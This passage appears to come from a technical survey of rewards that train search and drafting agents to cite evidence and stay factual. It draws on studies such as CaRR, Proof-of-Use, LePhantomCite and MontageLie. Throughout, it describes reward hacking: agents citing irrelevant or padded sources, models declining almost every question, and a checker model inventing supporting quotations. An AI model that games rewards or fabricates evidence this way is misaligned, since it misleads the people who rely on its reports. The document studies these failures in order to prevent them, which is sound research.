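| Always writes "helpful" | Off-topic text | 0.95 | 0.94 | +0.01 |
| Reads the results | Relevant-looking text | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.70 |
| Always writes "not helpful" | Relevant-looking text | 0.05 | 0.06 | +0.01 |

The test measures only the agent's verdict on each result, so an agent could judge every result correctly and still write its answer from memory. Off-topic text is also far easier to spot than near misses like those in Search Arena. The relevant-looking passage need not be true, so the agent learns to recognise relevance but not reliability.

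The last part of the reward scores the final answer:

answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness.

A stand-in judge, GPT-4o mini, scores how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and correctness comes from comparing the answer with a reference. The weight α depends on c, a running average of the agent's correctness:

α = σ(κ(τ − c)).

Here τ is the level of correctness at which the two scores count equally, and κ sets how sharply the weight shifts around it. With κ = 10 and τ = 0.5, for example, α is 0.95 when the agent gets 20% of questions right, 0.5 at 50% and 0.12 at 70%. Early in training, correct answers are too rare to teach the agent much, but the judge can score support for any answer that follows a valid citation step.

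The total reward is the plain average of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. In this example, once the agent gets 70% of questions right, a correct answer with full support earns only 0.04 more than a correct answer with none. The check on the final answer therefore weakens as the agent improves, even if it improves by recalling more answers.

### What Proof-of-Use improved

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate examples from GPT-5, then trained it further with GRPO. The training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They have short answers, but answering them requires combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

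| Model | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Average of five other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof-of-Use, imitation only | 45.5 | 41.9 | 41.1 |
| DeepResearcher | 64.3 | 66.6 | 60.3 |
| DeepResearcher, larger tool set | 61.7 | 67.4 | 58.4 |
| Proof-of-Use | 67.2 | 78.0 | 65.3 |

Proof-of-Use had the highest judged score on all seven sets. By word overlap with the reference answer, it came first on only four, one of them by 0.1 points. Word overlap is the more independent measure because the model was trained on a language model's judgements of correctness.

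The Proof-of-Use agent's score also fell less when a useless tool was added. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, DeepResearcher's score dropped from 38.9 to 31.8, and the Proof-of-Use agent's from 45.6 to 43.9. Removing the support score made training unstable, with frequent collapses. Testing two steps per draft instead of one improved the final result. The paper reports its ablations as training curves, without exact figures.

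These results don't show how often the agent's answer changed when its evidence did, although Ma and colleagues include this in their definition of tool-call hacking. An agent could get more answers right by searching better while still ignoring some of what it cites. Measuring how much an answer depends on its evidence would also need care. An answer that states a well-established fact shouldn't change when one source is removed, and an agent that repeats whatever an altered page states is using its evidence but trusting it too readily.

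### CaRR: evidence that leads to the answer

A citation can support its sentence and still be irrelevant to the question. One agent was given a paragraph of clues about a spy, her husband and their child, and had to find the nationality of a journalist she had helped with research for a novel. After 37 rounds, the agent went through several guesses, settled on "American" and cited a Wikipedia page describing David Ignatius as an American journalist and novelist. DR Tulu's per-claim reward would probably give that sentence a full score. But the agent had found nothing connecting Ignatius with the spy, and the correct answer was Australian.

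The example comes from *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which proposes citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR). The agent in the example was trained only on answer correctness. CaRR adds a score for showing how the evidence leads to the answer.

Before training, a language model splits each question into short statements, with placeholders for whatever the agent must identify. One training question asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. A simplified version has five statements:

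1. City A was once a country's capital.
2. Bus station B is in city A.
3. Bus station B gives access to highway C.
4. Road D was once part of highway C.
5. Organisation X took over road D in the early 1970s.

The score is the share of statements that pass three checks. The final response must name everything in the statement, the cited pages must support it, and a chain of other supported statements must connect it to the answer, X.

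Suppose an agent names Kingston, Highway 401, the Thousand Islands Parkway and the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, all with good sources, but doesn't name the bus station. Statements 2 and 3 fail because they need that name. Statement 1 is true and has a source, but it doesn't count either, because only statements 2 and 3 link it to the answer. The agent scores 2/5.

An agent trained on correctness alone took a similar shortcut on the full question. It used the last few clues to identify the right organisation, considered whether the city was Ottawa, and left the city out of its response. The agent trained with CaRR took 41 rounds, compared with the other agent's 21, and cited a source for every clue.

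The judge reads the text of all cited pages together, so a citation beside the wrong sentence still counts. This pooling would also reward an agent for citing every page it had seen, so Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 links. Their trained agent cited an average of only 4.3 pages in one test, so the limit probably had little effect there.

### Mixing the CaRR score with correctness

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0. A correct answer gets

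R = 0.7 + 0.3 × (CaRR score / highest CaRR score in the group).

If the best draft in a group scores 5/5, a correct draft that scores 2/5 gets a reward of 0.82. A wrong draft gets a reward of 0, however good its citations. Because each draft is scored relative to the best in its group, drafts that all take the same shortcut to the right answer each get 1.0, and comparing them does not discourage the shortcut.

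Zhang and colleagues trained 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on 2,234 questions. These scores are averages over four benchmarks of difficult search questions, on which the models could use twice as much text per question as during reinforcement learning.

| Training | 4B model | 30B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 30.3 | 37.6 |
| Correctness reward | 28.7 | 37.0 |
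| Correctness and CaRR | 36.6 | 43.0 |

The correctness reward helped at the text limit used in training, but the benefit disappeared when a higher limit let the agents search more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agents taking shortcuts that work on easier questions but fail on those that need careful checking.

They also examined how fully the 30B agents justified their answers to BrowseComp questions that all of them solved, which averaged 10.1 statements each.

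| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported | Supported and connected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Correctness reward | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Correctness and CaRR | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Training on correctness alone led the agent to give less evidence for its answers, even when they were right. CaRR more than reversed this decline, but the agent still justified only about half the statements.

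The ablations used the 4B model and the same four benchmarks.

| Reward | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Full reward | 36.6 |
| Without the naming check | 34.3 |
| Without the connection check | 31.9 |
| CaRR weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 30.8 |
| CaRR weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 32.4 |
| No CaRR score | 28.7 |
| CaRR score also paid for wrong answers | 27.1 |

Without the connection check, the agent learned to find things that fitted single statements but had no bearing on its answer. A per-claim citation score can't detect this kind of reward gaming.

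In this setting, the CaRR citation score helped only when it was limited to correct answers. Giving it to wrong answers was worse than not using it. On hard questions, nearly every draft in a group may be wrong, and drafts that run too long get 0. A wrong draft with good citations then scores above the group's average, so the agent learns to write more drafts like it.

People checked the judge's work on ten responses and agreed with 95.1% of its verdicts on whether the cited pages supported a statement.

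Zhang and colleagues also had their agents write research reports for DeepResearch Bench. The 30B model scored 42.0 after training with CaRR and 39.3 after training on correctness alone. The published scores cover comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following. They show that training on short-answer questions can improve reports, but they don't measure whether the citations became more accurate.

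### Penalties for irrelevant citations

CaRR's cap still lets an agent cite up to 20 pages without penalty. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) penalize their search agent, released that July, for each group of irrelevant pages it cites. (This Zhang is not the first author of the CaRR study.) They mainly wanted the agent to decline questions it couldn't answer, but they also rewarded it for citing the right documents. Without the penalty, it could have gotten full coverage by citing everything it retrieved.

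For every training question, the judge has a list of the facts needed to reach the answer. Coverage is the share of those facts found in the cited documents. The penalty is 0 if every citation is useful and distinct, 0.25 if under a quarter are irrelevant or redundant, 0.5 for up to half, and 1 beyond that. After standardising each score within the group, training uses

A = 2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × penalty.

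In this invented group of four, every answer is correct, so only the citations differ:

| Citations | Coverage | Penalty | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the documents needed | 1.0 | 0 | +3.58 |
| Every document retrieved | 1.0 | 1 | +1.27 |
| Half the documents needed | 0.5 | 0 | −2.42 |
| Half the documents needed | 0.5 | 0 | −2.42 |

Citing everything scores lower than citing precisely but much higher than missing evidence. If the first draft were like the last two, the draft that cites everything would score best in the group, and training would reinforce it. The penalty can therefore discourage over-citing only once the agent sometimes finds and cites the right documents. Zhang, Fan and colleagues did not test the agent without the penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

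Their results do show that a reward for declining to answer can easily go wrong. When an agent without preliminary training got a fixed 0.05 for declining, it declined 99.9% of questions. They replaced this with a reward of 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's earlier success rate on that question and γ is a setting between 0 and 1, and lowered the reward whenever the agent declined too often. With γ = 0.2, and ignoring that adjustment, declining earns more than answering only if the agent expects to be right less than about a quarter of the time. In an agent that had first learned from examples, the new reward raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

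### InternReviewer: limits on citing and searching

InternReviewer, released in August 2026, is closer to a drafting agent because it writes peer reviews of scientific papers. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained it with a sum of four scores. The quality term comes from POLAR-7B, a model that measures how closely a draft resembles a human review of the same paper. The others cover format, searching and citations, and follow fixed rules:

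| Behaviour | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No search | −1 |
| One or two rounds of searching | +1 |
| More searching | −0.6 |
| Citations in the text match the reference list | +1, otherwise −1 |
| The reference list has duplicates | −0.6 |
| The references are out of order | −0.3 |
| Any reference is missing from the search log | −1 |

The agent also loses reward if it cites each source more than 3.5 times on average, or if it misses its target number of references, typically two to five. The limit on searching is there because an agent might otherwise keep searching to avoid writing the review.

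After training, the agent kept to the search limit in every test. Its score for matching citations rose from −0.93 to 0.79, and its score for citing only retrieved papers rose from −0.82 to 0.86. By the published averages, these two scores account for nearly nine-tenths of the total increase in reward. Human readers noticed a much smaller difference, preferring the untrained model's reviews to human-written ones 80% of the time and the trained model's 85% of the time. Every published win rate is a multiple of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per model.

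GPT-5.2 did better still, at 90%, despite negative scores for citations and searching. Its search score was low because it searched more than the rules allowed. The rules may be too strict, since a reviewer who suspects that an idea isn't new may need more than two rounds to find the earlier paper.

Like DR Tulu's validity score, the citation check confirms that the agent retrieved a reference, but not that the reference supports the sentence. This allows tool-call hacking, because the agent must search and is expected to cite something even when the search fails. In one published example, the agent was reviewing a paper on a method for speeding up language-model reasoning. Its search returned five papers, four of them about planning, prompting or images. The agent put a citation in its notes after its own opinion that the paper under review addressed a genuine problem. Su and colleagues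 did not test the penalties separately or measure how often a cited paper was relevant.

### Replacing correctness with a rating

Proof-of-Use, CaRR and the abstention-aware agent all rely on answer correctness, whereas a drafting agent would rely on a quality rating. A developer who applies their lessons to reports has to assume that the rating can serve the same purpose as answer correctness.

For CaRR, that means assuming the rating rejects bad drafts about as reliably as an answer key does. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted most wrong answers once the model had been trained for approval. If ratings like theirs decided which drafts received a citation score, many wrong drafts would receive one, and CaRR's last ablation suggests this could do more harm than good.

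Proof-of-Use's changing weights rely on the same assumption. The schedule shifts weight from support to correctness, which is reasonable because correctness is the real goal. If a reviewer rating replaced correctness, the schedule would shift weight from the fact check to a score that polished prose can raise. A developer would probably do better to keep the weight on support fixed.

Both CaRR and the irrelevant-citation penalty also assume that someone can list the necessary evidence in advance. Zhang, Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not transfer directly to open-ended questions, which leave some requirements unstated. DeepRubric's criteria are the nearest substitute for such a list, since they come from the same documents as the question. But a report can make a good point that no criterion covers, and a judge using the criteria might treat the source for that point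 as irrelevant.

The altered-evidence test needs neither an answer key nor a list. A developer could replace a passage cited in a report, have the agent rewrite the paragraph and check whether the claim changed. Unlike Ma and colleagues' version, this would test the text itself. It would also take more compute, because the agent would have to write a new paragraph for each test instead of giving the probability of one word.

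## Legal citation checks and misleading true statements: what the checker misses

All the rewards described so far depend on two assumptions, that the checker's verdicts are mostly right and that a draft is accurate if its claims pass. Legal citations are a good test of the first assumption because a brief can misuse a real case in several ways, and researchers can look up whether it has.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, combined their own search with other trackers and identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of citations that were invented or carried the wrong case name fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% with a mid-2024 GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. (This Liu is not the first author of the 2023 search-engine audit.)

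Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. The researchers inserted errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are language models' statements of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

The checkers were agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and could take up to 30 steps per text. The last two columns give the share of errors in the test set that GPT-5 and Claude Code (running on Claude Opus 4.8) found.

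| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent case | Invented a reference | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number within the right case | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | Altered what the case decided, or used a model's false statement of it | 83.2% | 66.4% |

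*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database lookup can catch the first two kinds of error, but the other three require the text of the opinion. Wrong page numbers are the hardest to catch, partly because free databases often leave out the official ones. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

### How many flags are false alarms

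Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 | False alarms per 100 real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% | 100 |
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% | 329 |
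| Claude Code | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | 20 |

The GPT-5 agent finds the most errors, but about three in five of its flags are wrong. Claude Code misses more errors but raises far fewer false alarms.

Some apparent false alarms turned out to be correct. Liu and colleagues looked into them, found 17 mistakes by the people who wrote the briefs, such as a reference to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276, and corrected the answer key. They did this only for flags about non-existent cases, names and quotations. Some flags about wrong page numbers or misdescribed cases may also be correct but still count as false alarms, so the true precision could be somewhat higher.

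In other ways the benchmark favors the checkers, because about a quarter of its citations are wrong (1,107 wrong and 3,392 correct). If the test set has the same mix and every false alarm falls on a correct citation, the GPT-5 agent raises about 0.40 false alarms per correct citation and Claude Code about 0.06. At those rates, if only 5% of a brief's citations were wrong, about 10% of the GPT-5 agent's flags and about 34% of Claude Code's would be real errors.

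### What a penalty for every flag would teach

If a drafting agent loses one point per flag, the rates above give these estimates of how many points it saves on average by changing one citation.

| Change to the draft | GPT-5 agent as checker | Claude Code as checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a wrong citation with a correct one | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Delete a wrong citation | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Delete a correct citation | 0.40 | 0.06 |

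When the GPT-5 agent is the checker, deleting a correct citation reduces the penalty almost as much as fixing a wrong one, and it takes no research. Training on this penalty alone would teach the drafting agent to cite less, whether or not its citations were correct.

A credit for each citation could offset this. For the drafting agent to gain from correct citations and lose from wrong ones, the credit must be between 0.40 and 0.84 points with the GPT-5 agent as the checker, or between 0.06 and 0.63 with Claude Code. Claude Code's wider range gives a developer more room for error. A strict gate, which gives no reward to a brief with any flag, would be unworkable with the GPT-5 agent. If false alarms were independent, about one in 27,000 briefs with 20 correct citations would pass, compared with about one in four under Claude Code.

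Research on mathematics and coding is more optimistic about imperfect checkers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. If a checker passes a share m of wrong answers and rejects a share f of correct ones, the expected reward is

E[reward] = m + (1 − m − f) × c,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant m. Random errors therefore shrink the difference between right and wrong answers to J = 1 − m − f, which is about 0.44 for the GPT-5 agent and 0.56 for Claude Code. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noise mainly slows learning as long as J is above zero.

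*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes a coding experiment with error rates close to the GPT-5 agent's. When the verifier rejected 40% of correct programs and accepted 15% of wrong ones, the best test score during training was 0.901. When both error rates were 5%, it was 0.892. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small difference means little, but heavy random noise did no visible harm.

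This reassurance doesn't apply to a penalty on citations, because the agent can lower its risk of a false alarm by including fewer citations in a brief. A model solving a maths problem has to give an answer, so every draft runs the same risk.

The false alarms also follow a pattern. About 10% of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener, often because they used a paid database's numbering. Of the 132 correct citations of this kind in the test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, the GPT-5 agent 25% and Claude Code 11%. An agent penalized for Gemini's flags would learn to avoid cases that CourtListener lacks, even if one of them was the closest precedent, and to cite famous decisions instead.

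The drafting agent could also learn to leave out page numbers, since a citation without one can't have the wrong page. That would make the brief worse. In one case Liu and colleagues describe, a federal court warned an attorney that it would disregard case citations without page numbers.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of a checker's errors matters more than their rate, because a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors. In one arithmetic experiment they describe, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicts the damage from such errors.

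One fix is to recheck only what the first checker rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an appeal step, in which a language model reviews answers that a fast, rule-based checker has marked wrong. For a brief, the first check could be a database lookup, followed by a wider search for any citations it doesn't find. The GPT-5 agent confirmed 40 of the 132 missing citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. A reward could treat undecided citations as neutral instead of penalising them.

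Rechecking only the rejected citations would also save money, because the GPT-5 agent took 15.3 steps per excerpt, or roughly four per citation. At that rate, checking eight drafts with 20 citations each would take about 700 steps per training question.

### When the checker has the right page

Even with better access to court opinions, checkers would still miss some citation errors. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a passage from a court opinion or brief, along with the text of the cited page, and asked whether the page supported the passage. The models detected 93–100% of the errors when Verma had replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, but when he had changed only the page number, they detected 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

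A stricter prompt told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the case was on the right subject. The results below are for court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | False alarms | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
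| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |

J is the first rate minus the second. The stricter prompt raised J for the first three models but lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.47 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at errors caught would choose the stricter prompt for that model and get a weaker training signal.

In about two-thirds of GPT-5's misses, it wrote that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" said something that wasn't there. For one passage that quoted a rule about reading statements in context, Verma substituted a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a supporting sentence. When GPT-5 missed an error in a passage with a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. A simple text search, like the one GopherCite used, could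 have caught most of those errors without any judgement about the law.

### What legal quality includes besides citations

A brief with perfect citations can still leave out a decisive fact or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, worked with legal experts to divide the quality of a legal answer into three scores, all for Chinese law:

- **Style** measures how close the writing is to real court judgments, using legal vocabulary, emotive words, conjunctions, sentence length and common phrases.
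- **Element** covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision.
- **Chain** covers whether the reasoning steps are in order, complete, correct and free of repetition.

A program computes Style. A language model scores each of Element's four parts from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer. Chain uses either fixed rules or a language model, depending on the task. The Element instructions give the highest statute score to an answer that names the law, gives the article number and states the rule. The judge is also instructed to penalise fabricated content, but it cannot look up statutes. A precise but invented article number could therefore score higher than an honest, vague reference.

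Cai and colleagues trained reward models on these scores, then used the reward models to train a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each score. For comparison, they also trained versions with an outcome reward. For Element and Chain, the outcome reward compared the final answer with a reference, and for Style it measured word overlap with a reference text.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element average | Choosing statutes (part of Element) | Chain |
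| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.08 | 57.8 | 76.8 | 53.6 |
| Imitation | 7.32 | 60.6 | 75.5 | 56.0 |
| Imitation and outcome reward | 8.43 | 60.9 | 80.5 | 55.3 |
| Imitation and quality reward | 8.54 | 66.7 | 78.6 | 56.4 |

The quality reward gave the best overall result on all three scores, but comparing answers with a reference worked better for choosing statutes. In the Chain tests, the legal basis score fell from 42.1 to 39.6 after training on the quality reward, although the overall score rose. This is a reason to add a direct check of statutes to such a reward. Cai and colleagues leave open how to combine even their own three scores.

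### True statements in a false order

A checker can also be right about every claim and still pass a misleading draft. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. All three events happened, so a checker that looks at them separately finds nothing wrong.

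Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, each with four false versions. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events in the order they happened. A program shuffled the events, and the model wrote them up one at a time as if each had followed the last. The measure of disorder is

D = pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events.

The easiest false versions reverse 80–90% of pairs, and the hardest reverse only 5–15%. The benchmark also includes accurate summaries retold with devices such as flashbacks, so a checker can't simply penalise any text that is out of chronological order.

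The scores below are roughly the chance that a checker rates a true version above a false one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | Average | Hardest versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o mini reading the whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than chance even though it ran on GPT-4o mini, which scored 64.2% when it judged the text as a whole. Splitting the text into claims had removed the information about order. Stronger models released since Zheng and colleagues ran their tests may do better on whole texts, but they wouldn't help a method that discards the order before checking.

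DoveScore is their proposed repair. It separates events from descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", checks both against the source, and compares the order of the supported events with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × E × (1 − D) + (1 − α) × S,

where E is the share of events that the source supports, S is the same share for descriptions, and α is the proportion of facts that are events. Moving Amy's outing to the front reverses two of three pairs, so D is 0.67. A text with only these three events gets a DoveScore of 0.33 and a factual precision of 1.

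This is almost 15 points better than FActScore but only one point better than the whole-text judge. DoveScore has difficulty partly because it counts every reversed pair equally. An account of eight events has 28 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the score by less than 0.04, even if one caused the other.

The results from Zheng and colleagues show that rewarding each claim separately would do nothing to discourage a drafting agent from misordering events. A report that places a company's layoffs before the fall in sales that led to them would keep its full score. Zheng and colleagues wrote their texts to deceive, so the results don't show how often a drafting agent makes this mistake by accident.

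### Repeated and trivial claims

An older weakness is that obvious statements count as much as informative ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect FActScore by repeating that Biden is a human. To test how easily a model could learn this, they trained Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of trivial or repeated facts.

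| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without Core, GPT-2's empty biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's normal ones. Jiang and colleagues also added errors to ordinary biographies and then padded them with filler. With enough filler, the corrupted versions scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but not when the score included Core.

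Core works between claim extraction and checking. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject in the field, such as "this person exists". Each extracted claim c gets a weight,

w(c) = −log P(c | the obvious statements),

where an entailment model estimates the probability. A claim that is 99% likely given the list has a weight of about 0.01, and one that is 2% likely has a weight of about 3.9. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another, leaving out any that the obvious statements already imply. Only the selected claims count towards factual precision.

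Choosing claims by weight also stops a text from earning partial credit by hedging. If a text says a coin landed both heads and tails, ordinary claim splitting can produce one true claim and one false one, for a score of 50%. Core keeps the less likely combined claim, which is false, so the text scores 0.

Core was an evaluation tool, and Jiang and colleagues did not train a model against it. It depends on the entailment models being correct. It would also keep specific facts unrelated to the question, like the immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes, unless the developer turns on an optional relevance filter. It does not check order, so Amy's three events would all pass.

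### What a human reviewer would catch

The reviewer's rating can make up for only some of these failures. This table assumes a careful reader with no special knowledge of the subject.

| Failure | Reading only the draft | With the sources open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated or trivial claims | Likely to notice | Likely to notice |
| Invented case | Likely to miss | Likely to notice |
| Correct citation flagged as false | Unable to tell | Likely to notice, given access to a full database |
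| Wrong page | Likely to miss | Likely to notice after reading the page |
| One or two words changed in a quotation | Likely to miss | Easy to miss |
| True events in a false order | Likely to miss | Easy to miss |

The best evidence about wrong pages comes from Verma's three legal analysts, who judged a small sample of citations without seeing the answer key. They agreed with the key 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs, so people with legal training can evidently do this task when they can see the page. A reviewer who reads only the checker's explanation could be worse off than one with no checker, because the sentences GPT-5 invents sound like evidence.

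Small changes to quotations are harder for people to notice. Lawyers wrote the briefs in LePhantomCite for appeal courts, and several of the 17 mistakes the agent found were misquotations, including "jurisdiction over all" for "jurisdiction of all". A program is better suited than a person to comparing a quotation with its source.

The checker and the reviewer are both most likely to miss reordered events. In a sample of 200 false versions from MontageLie, annotators judged that 94–98% at each difficulty level read smoothly. They also found that 96–100% differed in meaning from the true summary, but they had that summary to compare with. A reviewer who looks up the events one by one will confirm all of them, and would notice the problem only by writing down when each event happened and comparing that order with the draft's.

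## An independent reproduction of five factuality training methods

The teams that designed the rewards reported most of the gains in the earlier sections, and each team chose its own model, questions and judge. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues, who work at the Norwegian fact-checking company Factiverse and three universities, released the first independent test of five such methods. They rebuilt each method in its original set-up as closely as they could, then applied each one to the same starting model and compared the results on shared tests.

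Two of the methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, are familiar. FLAME uses separate preference pairs for quality and accuracy. FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance. The other three methods are FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH.

### FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, and trains the model to write more like the good ones. An answer is good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence is good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. With Gemma-2B, a small Google model, F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5. Most of the gain came from longer answers, since claims per answer doubled from 66.8 to 135.1 while precision rose about two points.

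Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, check the facts in a reasoning model's chain of thought instead of its answer. Their reward is

The reward R is the sum of a format score (+1 or −1), an answer score (+2 if correct, +1 if the model declines, −1 if wrong), and the share of facts in the reasoning that the evidence supports.

If the model has a chance p of being right, answering scores an average of 3p − 1 on the answer term, so declining scores higher whenever p is below 2/3. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard short-answer questions, training reduced wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%, while correct answers stayed at 1.7%. The fact term contributed little to this change. With the format term alone, 74.0% of responses were wrong. Adding the fact term raised that to 80.7%, and adding the answer term instead lowered it to 60.7%.

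*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts by sampling six answers to each training question. If at least one is correct, the model counts as knowing the answer, and if all six mean the same thing, it counts as honest. These two tests give four "knowledge states", and the prompt describes the state in words. The reward is one point for a correct answer plus a bonus or penalty for the state. As the formula stands, the bonus or penalty is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't favour one answer over another. Finally, a separate model corrects the answer using passages from Wikipedia.

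### Results in the original set-ups

None of the five methods reproduced in full.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME, FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary preference training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL's released model, accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
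| Meta's method, factual precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, change in precision from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

The reproduction confirmed that FLAME improves accuracy, although the gain was smaller than it appears in the first row. The reproduced model beat one with ordinary preference training by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original. The reproduction did not support the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness. Part of the loss in helpfulness came before any preference training. After the first stage alone, the factual version won 19.3% of comparisons and the ordinary version won 26.1%. But Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, and OpenAI had retired the judge they used, so the substitutes may explain some of the difference between the original and reproduced results.

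FactAlign's result depends on the model tested. The version of Llama 3 8B that Huang and Chen released scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting model. It made about as many claims, with 19% fewer unsupported ones, so the gain didn't come from length. The retrained Gemma-2B got worse, but Amatya and colleagues had left out the general preference data that the original recipe includes. In Huang and Chen's own ablation, training without that data also left F1@100 slightly below the starting point, at 61.3.

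KnowRL's row is the most misleading in the table because its accuracy figure leaves out the questions the model declined, which makes the training look successful. The released model declined 93.0% of the 500 questions in the reproduction, up from 10.2% for the model it started from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, and two correct out of 35 attempts gives an accuracy of 5.7%.

Training KnowRL from scratch was also sensitive to the setup. Four runs ended with the model declining at least 97% of questions. A fifth kept refusals near 0.2%, and it was the only one to combine a preliminary imitation stage with the paper's learning rate, which is a tenth of the one in the released code. Neither the imitation stage nor the lower learning rate was enough on its own to prevent the widespread refusals.

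For Meta's method, the reproduction ran 400 training steps, about 11% as many as the original. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on other factual instructions, compared with about 20 in the original. The number of supported claims fell on both kinds of prompt, and the reward hardly changed during training.

FAITH's model never declined to answer a question, although it classed 17% to 56% of the questions in each test set as unknown. Amatya and colleagues lacked the data for the final correction step, so they compared their result with that of the published version without this step. They wrote to all five teams about such gaps, and only FAITH's team had replied when the study came out.

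### One model, shared tests

In the second stage, every method started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To save computing power, the researchers trained adapters, small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. VeriScore scored biographies and answers to Alpaca-Fact, a set of everyday instructions that call for facts. GPT-4o graded short answers to SimpleQA and TruthfulQA.

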